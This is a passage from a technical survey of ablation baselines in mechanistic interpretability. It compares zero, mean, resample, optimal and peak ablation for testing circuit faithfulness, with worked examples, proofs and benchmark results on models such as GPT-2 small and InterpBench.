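The number $\lambda$ is the *dose*. It is $+1$ at the component's own activation, $0$ at the midpoint and $-1$ at the partner's activation. We can apply the scale to Example 1, where the component is 4 or 2 and the output is a sum:

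| Replacement | Dose when $a = 4$ | Dose when $a = 2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | $-3$ | $+3$ |
| Mean | $0$ | $0$ |
| Donor with the same value | $+1$ | $+1$ |
| Donor with the other value | $-1$ | $-1$ |

In this example, zero ablation triples the signal on both prompts and reverses its direction on one, although it is meant to remove the signal. Substituting a donor's value either leaves the signal unchanged or reverses it completely. Only mean ablation removes the signal, and it does so because the example has just two equally common values.

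Ahmad and colleagues tested the idea on four language models that judge whether statements are true. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for just over half of the total effect on the verdict. When the researchers varied the dose to these neurons between $-1$ and $+1$, the contributions of 68 of 81 later units changed roughly linearly. Beyond $-1$, the response levelled off. An ablation outside this range therefore removes more of the signal and also changes how the later units respond. For the Gemma model's neuron, the doses produced by zero and mean ablation varied from prompt to prompt.

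The midpoint is neutral only for the chosen pair of prompts. It keeps whatever the two have in common, and pairing either prompt with a different one would give a different midpoint.

### Deletion and spoofing

Li and Janson separate two ways in which a replacement can harm the model. *Deletion* is the loss of true information about the prompt. *Spoofing* is harm from misleading information that the replacement inserts, and it takes two forms:

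- The replacement makes the model treat the prompt as a different one, as when a donor supplies "Anna".
- The replacement conflicts with what the intact components convey. The model then treats the prompt in a way it never treated any training input, and its later activations may become incoherent.

Li and Janson can compare baselines in these terms because they distinguish total from partial ablation. Every total ablation removes all of the component's information about the prompt, so all total ablations delete the same amount. When one does more damage than another, they attribute the difference to spoofing.

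A paired counterfactual is a partial replacement, so it deletes less information, but the words its donor prompt shares with the original prompt also reduce conflict with the intact components. Under a strict reading of the definition, Wang and colleagues' mean ablation is also partial, because they compute a separate average for each template, which preserves information about which template the prompt came from.

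The distinction also weakens the argument that resampling keeps the model on-distribution. A donor's activation is a normal value for the component that receives it, but the other components keep their values from the original prompt. Li and Janson point out that the activations in a layer almost determine one another, so changing nearly any one of them creates a combination that the model would never produce.

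Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, prove a geometric version of this. Suppose a layer's natural states fill a disc of radius $r$ centred on the origin. Taking the first coordinate from the natural state $(r, 0)$ and the second from the natural state $(0, r)$ gives $(r, r)$, which is $\sqrt{2}\,r$ from the centre and therefore outside the disc. They show that mixing coordinates can produce a point outside the natural region whatever its shape, unless it is a box with sides parallel to the axes.

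A possible remedy from statistical work on variable importance is to draw the replacement from values that are plausible given all the other variables, but this doesn't help much inside a network. If the rest of the layer almost determines a neuron's value, every plausible replacement is close to the original, and the ablation removes almost nothing.

### Why no total ablation beats the optimal constant

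Li and Janson argue for optimal ablation on the grounds that ablating a component should measure the best performance the model could achieve on the task without that component's information, because any worse result includes harm from the replacement itself. A constant can always achieve this best performance, because a random replacement is a mixture of constants and can't do better on average than the best of them.

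Let $g(a)$ be the average loss when a researcher fixes the component at $a$:

$$g(a) = \mathbb{E}_{X \sim D}\big[L(M_a(X), M(X))\big]$$

The optimal constant $a^*$ minimises $g$. Any other total ablation inserts a value $A$, which may be random but is independent of $X$. Its average loss is

$$\mathbb{E}_{X,A}\big[L(M_A(X), M(X))\big] = \mathbb{E}_A\Big[\mathbb{E}_X\big[L(M_A(X), M(X)) \mid A\big]\Big] = \mathbb{E}_A[g(A)] \;\ge\; g(a^*)$$

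The first step averages over prompts for each value of $A$, and then over the values of $A$. In the second step, $A$ is independent of the prompt, so the inner average still covers the whole task when $A = a$ and equals $g(a)$. The inequality holds because $g(a)$ is never below $g(a^*)$. The result applies to zeros, averages and independent donors, whichever reference inputs supply them.

So if a circuit hypothesis fails under optimal ablation, it also fails under zero, mean and resample ablation with the same loss and threshold. Failure under optimal ablation is strong evidence that the behaviour depends on information about the prompt carried by the complement, since no constant can replace it. Failure under zero ablation alone might only mean that zero was a poor replacement value.

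This order does not cover paired counterfactuals, because their donors depend on the prompt and so the second step of the proof fails. In Example 1, the paired loss $2\sigma^2(1 - \rho)$ is below the optimal loss $\sigma^2$ when the correlation $\rho$ is above one half, and above it when $\rho$ is lower. A hypothesis can therefore pass either test and fail the other.

The guarantee has practical limits:

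- Gradient descent may not find the best constant, so a failure can reflect a poor search. Researchers can partly check for this by comparing the fitted constant with zero and the mean.
- The competing baselines must follow the same rules. In their circuit experiments, Li and Janson fit one constant per component and use it at almost every position in the text, while their averages and donors vary by position. The proof doesn't cover that comparison, although the fitted constants still gave lower losses.
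- The proof concerns an average loss, such as KL divergence. It says nothing about logit difference recovered, which can go above 100%.

*Causal Mechanism Reduction* (2026), which is about pruning networks, gives an approximate formula for the best constant. It replaces the loss near each prompt's own activation $a_s$ with a parabola of slope $g_s$ and curvature $h_s$:

$$c^* = \frac{\sum_s h_s a_s}{\sum_s h_s} - \frac{\sum_s g_s}{\sum_s h_s}$$

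If the loss measures distance from the intact model's output, it is lowest at the component's own activation. The slopes there are zero, so the second term disappears. The constant is then an average of the activations that gives more weight to prompts where the output is more sensitive to the component. With activations of 4 and 2 and curvatures of 3 and 1, the constant is 3.5 instead of the plain mean of 3.

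The formula can fail badly when the loss is not close to a parabola. In Example 2 the two activations have equal curvature, so the formula gives their mean, 0, which eliminates the output.

Li and Janson attribute all of the loss above the optimum to spoofing. In Example 1, zero ablation adds 10 to the loss and optimal ablation adds 1, so on their account 9 of the 10 comes from spoofing. But that 9 is $m^2$, the loss from removing a constant that the later computation needs. If the hypothesis is that the model can run without the component, the test should count this loss. Optimal ablation is therefore the best choice for questions about information, but not for every question a circuit claim might raise. Miller and colleagues similarly write that the ablation partly determines the task.

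### Whether fitted constants make the test too easy

Researchers fit an optimal constant to the task's prompts, so it can carry information about the task. In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023), researchers averaged the outputs of a small set of attention heads over prompts for one task and summed the averages. When they inserted this constant vector into an unrelated prompt, the model performed the task. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) gives an example in which a vector from antonym prompts such as "hot: cold, fast: slow" makes a model complete "good:" with "bad", although the new prompt contains no examples.

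In a circuit test, constants outside the circuit could therefore specify the task. The circuit could then pass even if it left out the heads that normally infer the task from the prompt. Mean ablation has the same problem if the averages come from the task's own prompts, since function vectors are made from such averages.

Fitting can make the problem worse, because it searches for whatever constants give the right outputs. *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (Sinii, Gorbatovski et al., 2025) trained one constant vector per layer of a model and left all the original weights unchanged. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the vectors raised the accuracy of the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B from 0.63% to 73.84%. Training all the model's weights gave 78.91%.

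These vectors were added to an intact model and trained to earn a reward for correct answers, so the experiment doesn't test optimal ablation. But it shows that a few fitted constants can bring out an ability that a model rarely displays. Some of the effect may be simple, since a follow-up paper, *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues, 2025), found that the last layer's vector mainly made the model begin its answer with words such as "To" and "Step".

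A constant can also supply the most common answer. Suppose the intact model is certain of its answer, which is "yes" on 90% of prompts and "no" on the rest. Constants that make the model give "yes" a probability of 0.9 on every prompt produce an average KL divergence of 0.33, compared with 0.69 for an even guess. A circuit that does nothing would then pass if the threshold were 0.4. IOI is safer in this respect because its names are random. A constant could make names in general more likely, but it couldn't pick out "Mary" on the right prompts.

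Testing on new prompts doesn't remove this concern. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, fits its constants on training prompts and stops when the loss on separate validation prompts no longer improves. This prevents the constants from fitting quirks of particular prompts, but any task information they contain is just as useful on new prompts. The benchmark also fits the constants to predict the task's text, whereas Li and Janson fit them to match the intact model. Fitting to the text leaves more room for the constants to improve on the model's normal behavior.

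Li and Janson restrict each attention head's constant to the small space of outputs that the head can produce. They also use the same constant for all of a component's ablated outgoing connections. Using separate constants for GPT-2 small's 32,491 connections would require fitting many more numbers and might increase what the model can compute.

They also tested whether fitted constants could make an arbitrary circuit perform the task. They drew random circuits of about the same size as the ones their search had found, fitted constants for both, and compared the KL divergences:

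| Task | Random circuits | Circuit found by search |
|---|---|---|
| IOI | 2.723 | 0.176 |
| Greater-Than | 0.900 | 0.029 |

Greater-Than prompts ask for the end year of an event that began in a given year. On both tasks the random circuits did far worse, so constants alone do not produce the behaviour. The researchers stopped the fitting after 200 batches instead of the usual 10,000, but report that further training did little to help the random circuits.

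A random circuit with 400 to 500 of the model's connections probably has no working route from the names to the output, and constants can't create one. The test therefore doesn't rule out that a search adjusting the connections and the constants together might find a route that exists but that the model doesn't normally use. Li and Janson acknowledge this possibility but think it unlikely for complex tasks, because a model that kept many unused mechanisms would be wasting its capacity.

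Evidence from GPT-2 small is mixed. Other heads copy the name when researchers remove the name movers, so the model has more than one route. But Ahmad and colleagues argue that the heads that seem to take over after an ablation were already active. They think these heads normally counteract the signal and stop doing so when it is removed. Seven of the ten heads they could test in the IOI circuit behaved this way. This is consistent with Li and Janson's doubts about dormant mechanisms, but fitted constants might still change the balance between active routes.

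A useful control is to fit constants for the entire model, with no circuit. This gives the loss that can be reached with constants alone, and a circuit should get credit only for improving on that loss.

### When off-distribution states mislead

Chan and colleagues treat off-distribution states as a reason to distrust an ablation. Grant and colleagues found that three widely used intervention methods produce such states, but they argue that the harm depends on the claim being tested.

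Some changes cannot affect the next step of the computation. If a layer only adds two numbers, raising one by 1 and lowering the other by 1 leaves the sum unchanged, however unusual the new pair is. More generally, adding $v$ to the input $h$ of a layer with weights $W$ has no effect on $Wh$ if $Wv = 0$, because then $W(h + v) = Wh$. Such a change could still mislead someone studying what each number contributes separately.

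Other changes are harmless because the model's output doesn't depend on the detail that changed. Suppose two features are both 1 on some inputs and both 5 on others, and the model uses only the sign of the second. Swapping the second feature between inputs can create the pair $(5, 1)$, which never occurs naturally, but the output stays the same because the sign is still positive. This swap fairly tests whether the model uses anything besides the sign.

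Grant and colleagues also construct a small network in which an off-distribution state gives a misleading result. It has four inputs, $h_1$ to $h_4$, and three hidden units:

$$u_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(0.75h_1 + 0.25h_2 + 0.5h_4 - 0.5)$$
$$u_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(h_2 - 0.5)$$
$$u_3 = \mathrm{ReLU}(h_1 + h_2 - h_3 - h_4)$$

ReLU turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the others unchanged. The network assigns an input to class A if the three units add up to more than zero, and to class B otherwise. The natural states are $(1,0,1,0)$ and $(0,1,1,0)$ for class A, and $(0,0,1,0)$ and $(0,0,1,1)$ for class B.

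A researcher might try to turn B into A by adding the difference between the class averages, which is $(0.5, 0.5, 0, -0.5)$:

| State | $u_1$ | $u_2$ | $u_3$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First A state | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Second A state | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Either B state | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First B state, shifted | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second B state, shifted | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Average of the A states | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

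The first shifted state reaches class A through $u_3$, a unit that is inactive on every natural input. The intervention seems to have worked because both shifted states count as class A, but the first shows only that the network *can* reach A through $u_3$, which is not how it normally does.

The last row shows that mean ablation can fail without activating any hidden route, even when the mean lies directly between natural states. The average of the two A states activates neither of the units that normally identify class A, so the network assigns it to class B.

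A researcher may also miss the damage, depending on which prompts they test. Grant and colleagues add a class C and a context variable $v_4$ to the network. On natural inputs, C never wins while $v_4$ is below 1. After the shift that activates $u_3$, the network chooses C when $v_4$ is above 0.75 but still chooses A below that, so a researcher who tested only lower values would find nothing wrong.

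Grant and colleagues recommend repeating the test in different contexts and reporting how far an intervention moves the model from its natural states. They don't have a general method for telling harmful changes from harmless ones. The problem also affects comparisons between circuits, where *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) calls it context distortion.

### Peak ablation

Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024), in *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, suggest that a neuron has a default activation when the input contains nothing relevant to it, and that an ablation does more damage the further the replacement is from this default. They therefore propose *peak ablation*, which sets the neuron to its most common activation, a constant meant to be close to the default. To find it, they sort activations into narrow bins and take the middle of the fullest one.

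Peak ablation inserts the most common value, which isn't always the least harmful one. In Example 2, it would insert $+1$ or $-1$ and preserve the output, which the mean destroys. But in Example 1, it would insert 4 or 2, for an average loss of 2, twice the loss under the mean.

Results on real models also vary. When the researchers ablated a random half of the attention neurons in the language model Mistral 7B, its accuracy at predicting the next token fell from 60.1% to 51.3% with peak ablation, 49.7% with mean ablation and 48.0% with zero ablation. Accuracy was much lower with resampling, at 18% to 27%, but the replacement activations came from random characters, random tokens or generated text, not from prompts for the same task. In RoBERTa, a model that fills in missing words, zero ablation did better than peak ablation once 90% of the neurons were ablated.

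Li and Janson's proof also applies to peak ablation, so peak ablation can never have a lower loss than the optimal constant. Its advantage is that it chooses the constant without using the model's outputs, which avoids tuning the replacement to make a circuit pass. The constant can still carry information about the task if the activations used to choose it come from task prompts.

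## Controlled experiments with known mechanisms and equal-sized circuits

Nobody knows for certain which parts of GPT-2 small complete the IOI prompts, so when a circuit passes under one baseline and fails under another, it is hard to tell whether the circuit or the test is at fault. Some researchers avoid this problem by building models that carry out a known algorithm, so they can check a test's results against the known mechanism. Another option is to compare circuits of the same size and change only the baseline, so that no circuit scores better just because it keeps more of the model.

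### One program, two correct circuits

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) is a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer, without any training. The programs are written in RASP, a language whose operations translate into MLP blocks and attention heads. Each variable in the program gets a separate part of the residual stream.

One of their programs computes, at every position, the fraction of tokens so far that are "x". For the input y, x, z, x, w, the output is 0, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2, 2/5. An MLP block marks whether each token is an "x", and an attention head then averages these marks over the current token and all earlier ones. The model's other attention head and other MLP block do nothing.

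Miller and colleagues used this model, under the name X-Proportion, to ask which connections belong in the circuit. Four connections carry something the program uses:

| Connection | What the program uses from it | In the circuit under zero ablation? | In the circuit under resampling? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input to MLP block | Which tokens are "x" | Yes | Yes |
| MLP block to head | The marks | Yes | Yes |
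| Input to head | The position of each token | Yes | No |
| Head to output | The fraction | Yes | Yes |

The head uses the positions to select which marks to average. Positions don't depend on the tokens, so every donor supplies the same positional information as the original input. If a researcher resamples the connection from the input to the MLP block using the donor z, w, w, y, x, the model marks the donor's tokens and outputs the donor's fractions, which are 0, 0, 0, 0, 1/5. Resampling the connection from the input to the head instead leaves the output correct, because the positional information is unchanged. Averages taken separately at each position would also preserve this information, but replacing the input to the head with zeros erases it and makes the head average the wrong marks.

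Miller and colleagues conclude that a researcher has to decide whether working out the position is part of the task. The circuit has four connections if it is and three if it isn't. Learning more about the model wouldn't settle this, because the whole program is already known.

### An answer key that assumed zeros

Conmy and colleagues had earlier used X-Proportion, and a second compiled model called Reverse that reverses a list, to evaluate three methods that search for circuits automatically:

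- ACDC, their own method, works backwards from the output and removes each connection whose replacement barely changes the result.
- Subnetwork probing (SP) uses gradient descent to learn which components to keep.
- Head importance scoring (HISP) uses gradients to estimate how much each component matters.

They compared the connections each method kept against a list of the connections in the true circuit. The list had 10 connections for X-Proportion and 15 for Reverse, because their graph splits each attention head into several nodes. A method scores 1 if it perfectly separates true connections from false ones, and random guessing would score about 0.5.

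| Method | X-Proportion, donors | X-Proportion, zeros | Reverse, donors | Reverse, zeros |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.679 | 1.000 | 0.200 | 1.000 |
| SP | 0.525 | 0.829 | 0.193 | 0.801 |
| HISP | 0.679 | 0.679 | 0.577 | 0.577 |

The answer key listed the connections that the model needs when zeros replace everything else, including the positional connection. But in the main experiments, the search methods replaced activations with donor activations, so a method lost points for correctly dropping a connection that carried only constants. When ACDC also used zeros, it recovered both circuits perfectly.

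Miller and colleagues removed the mismatch by keeping resampling in the searches and deleting from the ground-truth circuits the connections that resampling makes unnecessary. All three methods then recovered both circuits perfectly.

The baseline was only part of the problem for SP and HISP. In the original experiments, these methods chose whole components, and the evaluation counted every connection between two chosen components as part of the circuit. Miller and colleagues changed both methods to choose individual connections, so the methods' perfect scores reflect this change as well as the new key. ACDC already worked on connections.

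Donor inputs preserve positions, which made ACDC miss the components that depend only on position. Conmy and colleagues knew this and randomised the position encodings in the donors. Position then varies between inputs, which should put the positional connection back into the circuit even under resampling. ACDC still scored low with donors, so the mismatched answer key may not explain the whole shortfall. The adjustment also means that changing only the donors can add a connection to the correct circuit or remove one.

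A researcher can read a compiled model's program to see which connections carry only constants, but in an ordinary model it is hard to predict what changing the baseline will do. For example, *Circuit Condensation* used donor activations and the same size setting to find docstring circuits in Llama-3.2-1B and the larger Llama-3.2-3B. Under mean ablation, the 1B circuit still scored 0.92, while the 3B circuit scored 0.00.

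### Models trained to contain a known circuit

Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) object in *InterpBench* that most of a compiled model's weights and activations are zero, and that no two of its variables share space in the residual stream. Zero is therefore a more natural value in these models than in trained ones. The researchers instead trained 86 small transformers to carry out known programs, and the weights of these transformers look much more like those of ordinary models.

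The training has three goals. The model has to give the right output. If a component that should represent a variable receives its activation from another input, the output has to change just as the program's output would. And if a component *outside* the circuit receives its activation from another input, the output has to stay correct. The penalty for breaking this last rule is

$$\sum_{b,\,s} \mathrm{Loss}\Big(y_b,\; M\big(b \mid \mathrm{do}(a_i = a_i(s))\big)\Big), \qquad i \notin C$$

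where $b$ is the tested input, $s$ is the donor, and $y_b$ is the correct output for $b$.

This rule is a resampling test. Gupta and colleagues point out that components outside the circuit can contribute a constant. Suppose a program computes $3x + 2$. A component outside the circuit could supply the 2 on every input, and training would not penalise it, because every donor also supplies a 2. If a researcher replaces that component with zero, every output is wrong by 2. The known circuits in InterpBench are therefore correct relative to resampling, whereas the original key for X-Proportion was correct relative to zero ablation.

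### Ranking circuits of equal size

Researchers also use faithfulness scores to choose between circuits. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, from October 2026, tests whether the score identifies the better of two circuits of the same size. Size matters because a larger circuit leaves less of the model to ablate, which usually preserves more of the behaviour.

The experiments cover fourteen tasks, each with a reference circuit. Four tasks use circuits that earlier researchers identified in pretrained language models, and the other ten come from InterpBench.

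| Task | What the model does | Size of the reference circuit |
|---|---|---|
| IOI | Names the indirect object | 963 connections |
| Greater-Than | Completes a year later than the starting year | 235 connections |
| Docstring | Names the next variable in a Python function's documentation | 24 connections |
| Acronym | Predicts the letters of an acronym | 8 attention heads |
| InterpBench (ten tasks) | Runs a known program | 72 to 587 connections |

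The researchers made alternatives to each reference circuit by removing some of its parts at random and adding the same number from outside the circuit. They replaced either a single part or 5%, 10%, 20%, 50% or 75% of the circuit, and made 30 random versions at each level. For IOI this gave 180 edited circuits, which form 16,110 pairs. They used no search method and kept every circuit, however badly it performed.

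They then measured each circuit in two ways. The faithfulness score $F$ is the negative of the average KL divergence from the intact model on 100 validation prompts, so a higher score is better. They calculated it separately under resampling, mean ablation and zero ablation. The second measure, $Q$, is the share of answers on 100 new prompts that match the intact model's answers:

$$Q(C) = \Pr_{x \in T}\big[\,\hat y_C(x) = \hat y_M(x)\,\big]$$

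Here $T$ is the set of test prompts, $\hat y_C(x)$ is the answer with only circuit $C$ intact, and $\hat y_M(x)$ is the intact model's answer, which counts as the target even when it is wrong. For Greater-Than, $Q$ is instead the share of answers that name a later year. The researchers measured $Q$ under resampling, with three donors for each prompt, whichever baseline they used for $F$.

If $B$ is the better circuit of a pair according to $Q$, and $W$ is the worse one, the score *misranks* the pair when

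$$Q(B) > Q(W) \quad \text{but} \quad F(W) > F(B)$$

The misranking rate is the share of all pairs for which this happens. Ties stay in the total but do not count as errors.

### Error rates under three baselines

In each cell of the table below, the first number is the misranking rate for pairs that include the reference circuit, and the second is the rate for pairs of edited circuits.

| Task | Resampling | Mean | Zero |
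|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 4.4% / 6.1% | 33.9% / 24.7% | 3.9% / 19.5% |
| Greater-Than | 1.7% / 4.4% | 1.7% / 6.2% | 55.6% / 53.4% |
| Docstring | 8.7% / 5.6% | 14.0% / 12.7% | 29.3% / 18.6% |
| Acronym | 5.8% / 7.8% | 15.8% / 20.2% | 5.8% / 33.8% |

On Greater-Than, the worse of two edited circuits scored higher under zero ablation slightly more than half the time. In those cases, the higher-scoring circuit matched the required behaviour 25.5 percentage points less often, on average, than the other. Mean ablation did almost as well as resampling on this task. On IOI, mean ablation was the least reliable baseline for comparisons with the reference, and zero ablation was about as reliable as resampling.

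The IOI result depends on the choice of score. When the researchers replaced KL divergence with the logit difference, the number of errors against the reference rose from 7 to 142 out of 180 under zero ablation and fell from 61 to 9 under mean ablation. This may be partly because they counted a larger logit difference as better without any upper limit, so a circuit could score higher by exceeding the intact model's logit difference.

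The share of connections replaced does not predict the errors well. Under mean ablation, 25 of the 30 IOI circuits with 5% of their connections replaced scored better than the reference on KL divergence, but none of those with 50% replaced did. On Greater-Than under zero ablation, 26 of the 30 circuits with 50% replaced scored better than the reference.

The most extreme errors come from the InterpBench models. In task 93, the reference circuit agrees with the model on 99.9% of answers. The 30 circuits with three quarters of their connections replaced agree on only 10.8% on average, but all of them scored higher than the reference under zero ablation. Across the task's 180 comparisons with the reference, there were 129 scoring errors under zero ablation, 2 under resampling and none under mean ablation.

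We would expect this if components outside the true circuit supply constants that the model needs, because only zero ablation removes those constants. An edited circuit that includes some of them can then score better than the true circuit, even though it has lost most of the computation.

### A yardstick that favours resampling

These comparisons do not treat the baselines equally, because $Q$ itself uses resampling. When $F$ uses zeros, a misranking means that a test with zeros and a test with donors rank the circuits differently. This can happen without either test being wrong.

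Take a model that outputs $p + q$, where $p$ is always 3 and $q$ is $+1$ or $-1$ equally often. Compare the circuit that keeps only $p$ with the one that keeps only $q$. The average squared errors are:

| Circuit | Zero | Mean | Resample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps $p$ | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Keeps $q$ | 9 | 0 | 0 |

Zero ablation ranks $p$ higher, because a model without the 3 is far from the right output. Resampling ranks $q$ higher, because $q$ carries all the information about the input and a donor supplies the 3 anyway. Each ranking is correct for the claim its baseline tests. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* measures $Q$ by resampling, and by that standard zero ablation misranks the pair. If it had measured $Q$ with zeros, resampling would be the method in error.

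Some of the higher error rates under zero ablation are probably disagreements of this kind. On Greater-Than, the two baselines that keep constants have similar error rates, and only zero ablation is much worse. The InterpBench results follow the same pattern, and InterpBench uses resampling both in training and as the standard of comparison. Neither result shows that zero ablation is bad at testing whether a circuit can work when the rest of the model contributes nothing.

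Constants cannot explain the errors under mean ablation on IOI, since mean ablation preserves constants. The nonlinear parts of the model may be responsible, as in Example 2. But this too would be a disagreement between two baselines, and the experiment has no independent standard for choosing between them. Measuring $Q$ under all three baselines would show how much of each error rate depends on the baseline used to measure $Q$.

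### Errors within resampling

When $F$ and $Q$ both use resampling, the choice of baseline cannot explain their disagreement. The score still misranked 5.7% of the pairs of edited circuits on the four pretrained-model tasks (2,879 of 50,535) and 3.1% across the ten InterpBench tasks.

Many of these errors are small. The median loss among the misranked pairs in the pretrained models was 1.0 percentage point, which on IOI is three of a circuit's 300 test answers (100 prompts with three donors each). Chance differences between the validation and test prompts could easily reverse the ranking of pairs this close.

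KL divergence and answer agreement also measure different things. Suppose there are only two possible answers, and the intact model gives the correct one a probability of 95% on one prompt and 52% on another. Circuit A gives the correct answer 60% and 52%, while circuit B gives it 95% and 48%. A prefers the same answer as the model on both prompts, so its $Q$ is 100%. B does so only on the first, so its $Q$ is 50%. But the average KL divergence is 0.166 for A and only 0.0016 for B. The score would misrank this pair relative to $Q$, although B is arguably the better copy of the model.

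Neither explanation fits the larger errors as easily. In 333 of the 2,879 misranked pairs, the preferred circuit was at least 5 percentage points worse, which on IOI means at least 15 of the 300 answers. These 333 are about 0.7% of all pairs, compared with 21% under zero ablation, though part of that 21% comes from the measure used for comparison.

The errors with large losses all came from comparisons between two edited circuits. Across the fourteen tasks, the score under resampling never ranked an edited circuit above the reference when the edited circuit was at least 5 points worse. A researcher who uses one baseline throughout can therefore expect the score to rank a good circuit above a much worse one, but it is less dependable for choosing between two flawed circuits.

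The researchers also checked whether other scores avoid the problem. Besides the logit difference, they used the *probability difference*, which is the total probability of the correct answers minus that of the wrong ones. Under resampling, the misranking rates for pairs of edited circuits across all fourteen tasks were 3.7% for KL divergence, 6.1% for logit difference and 5.2% for probability difference. On the pretrained models, all three scores favored the wrong circuit in 5,809 of 151,605 comparisons, counting the three baselines together, so agreement between the scores did not guarantee a good choice.

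### Circuits from search methods

Random edits produce circuits that nobody would propose, so the researchers repeated the test on circuits found by four search methods: ACDC, Edge-SP, edge attribution patching (EAP) and EAP-IG. Edge-SP is a version of subnetwork probing that chooses individual connections. EAP uses gradients to estimate the effect of replacing each connection, and EAP-IG makes the estimate more accurate by combining gradients from several points between the original activation and its replacement. Each method ran 30 times on each of the fourteen tasks, producing 1,680 circuits, all cut to the size of the reference.

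On the pretrained models, the misranking rates for pairs of circuits from the same method were:

| Method | Resampling | Mean | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% | 23.1% | 44.1% |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% | 46.2% | 37.6% |
| ACDC | 20.6% | 25.2% | 39.9% |
| Edge-SP | 13.2% | 18.8% | 42.9% |

Misranking rates under resampling are two to four times as high as for edited circuits, but the losses are smaller. The median loss was 0.67 points, and only 36 of the 959 misranked pairs involved a loss of 5 points or more. This is probably because circuits from the same method resemble one another. Average agreement for the edited IOI circuits ranged from 99% after one replacement to 48% after the heaviest editing, and pairs that far apart are easy to rank. The 30 circuits that EAP-IG found for IOI averaged 98.1%, so most comparisons between them were close.

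Someone choosing among 30 runs of the same method therefore usually loses little from a misranking under resampling. Under zero ablation, 506 of the 2,192 misranked pairs had losses of at least 5 points. $Q$ again used resampling, so these figures measure the loss from choosing a circuit under zero ablation when its behaviour under resampling matters.

### Restoring parts of the intact model

The explanation in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* is *context distortion*, the change that replacement values make to the inputs of a circuit's components. A circuit that is less disrupted by these changes may score higher than one that better reproduces the model's behaviour.

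To test this, the researchers selected 100 misranked pairs from the search results. All were misranked on both the validation and test prompts, with losses of at least 0.5 points and an average loss of 3.4 points. Half of the errors occurred under resampling, a quarter under mean ablation and a quarter under zero ablation.

For each pair, they undid part of the ablation. They chose a set $R$ of connections and gave them back their original signals wherever a circuit left them out:

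$$\tilde a_e = \begin{cases} a_e(x) & \text{if } e \in R \\ \text{the original replacement} & \text{if } e \notin R \end{cases} \qquad \text{for every connection } e \notin C$$

The circuits and the earlier judgement of which one was better stayed the same. The experiment tested only whether the better circuit would now get the better score.

The researchers grouped connections by the component that receives them. They restored 80% of the groups, then 40%, 20%, 10% and 5%, with ten random choices at each level. When a choice corrected the ranking on the validation prompts, they tried it on the test prompts and counted it only if it worked there too.

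This procedure corrected 96 of the 100 errors:

| Original baseline | Errors corrected |
|---|---|
| Resampling | 49 of 50 |
| Mean | 23 of 25 |
| Zero | 24 of 25 |

In 60 cases, restoring about 5% of the groups was enough. The median successful choice at that level restored the signals to one component through 17 connections. The resampling result matters most because the yardstick and the score used the same baseline in those 50 cases. It suggests that activations from real prompts can also distort the context.

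But the test has two weaknesses. First, the restored signals carry true information about the prompt, so a restored connection may supply both a more normal context and part of the computation the circuit lacks. The researchers acknowledge this, which is why they do not propose restoration as a new faithfulness score.

The other weakness is that the search could make up to 50 attempts for each pair. If restoring a random set of connections had a 5% chance of reversing any ranking, right or wrong, 50 independent attempts would reverse about 92% of the pairs at least once. The test prompts don't rule this out, because they only show that a reversal is stable on new prompts. The researchers did not run a matched control, such as applying the same search to correctly ranked pairs and counting how many become wrong. If few did, the case for context distortion would be much stronger.

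## Published circuits re-tested under other baselines

Unlike circuits produced by random edits or repeated search runs, published circuits come with an account of what their parts do. Other researchers have re-scored several of them after changing the baseline, and some of the new scores would have given the original researchers a very different view of their circuit.

### Seven studies, seven methods

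Miller and colleagues break a circuit test down into six choices: how finely to divide the model; whether to replace whole components, single connections or longer paths; which value to insert; whether to treat token positions separately; whether to insert or remove the task's information; and whether to intervene on the circuit or its complement. They compared seven well-known studies and found that no two had made the same six choices.

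In the table, a *clean* prompt poses the task and a *corrupted* prompt is an altered version of it.

| Study | Parts replaced | Replacement | Token positions | Where |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender bias | Heads and neurons | Clean donor | All | Circuit |
| Factual recall | Layers | Clean donor | Specific | Circuit |
| IOI | Heads | Mean | Specific | Complement |
| ACDC | Connections | Corrupted donor | All | Complement |
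| Docstring | Heads | Clean donor | All | Circuit |
| Greater-Than | Paths | Corrupted donor | All | Complement |
| Sports Players | Paths | Corrupted donor | Specific | Complement |

Six of the seven studies used donors, the IOI study used averages, and none used zeros. The studies therefore differ mostly in choices other than the baseline. For example, the Greater-Than and Sports Players studies differ only in how they treat token positions.

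The three studies with clean donors ran the test in reverse. They gave the model a corrupted prompt, inserted the circuit's activations from the clean prompt, and checked whether the right answer came back. This test is easier to pass. Suppose head B is in the circuit and normally receives useful information from head A, which is not. B's clean activation already reflects A's output, so inserting it restores part of A's effect. If the researcher instead runs the clean prompt and replaces A's activation, B no longer receives that information.

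### The IOI circuit

Wang and colleagues got their score of 87% by replacing whole heads with averages over about seven ABC prompts per template. Miller and colleagues tested the same circuit with different ablation procedures. In the version that used donor prompts, each replacement came from an ABC prompt with the same template, place and object as the tested prompt. They call this resample ablation, but it is the paired kind.

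| Change to the test | Effect on logit difference recovered |
|---|---|
| Donors instead of averages | Lower |
| Connections instead of whole heads | Much higher |
| No distinction between token positions | Lower |
| More ABC prompts in each average | Higher |
| Repeated name comes first in the prompt | Higher |
| Averaging each prompt's own percentage | Much higher |

Only the first and fourth rows concern the baseline. The drop with donors was statistically significant when the researchers replaced whole heads, but not when they replaced connections.

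Donor activations seem to lower this score by interfering with nonlinear steps, such as the computation of where the circuit's own heads attend. The names that a donor promotes have little effect on the logit difference, and if everything after the replaced heads were linear, the average logit difference over many donors would equal its value under mean ablation.

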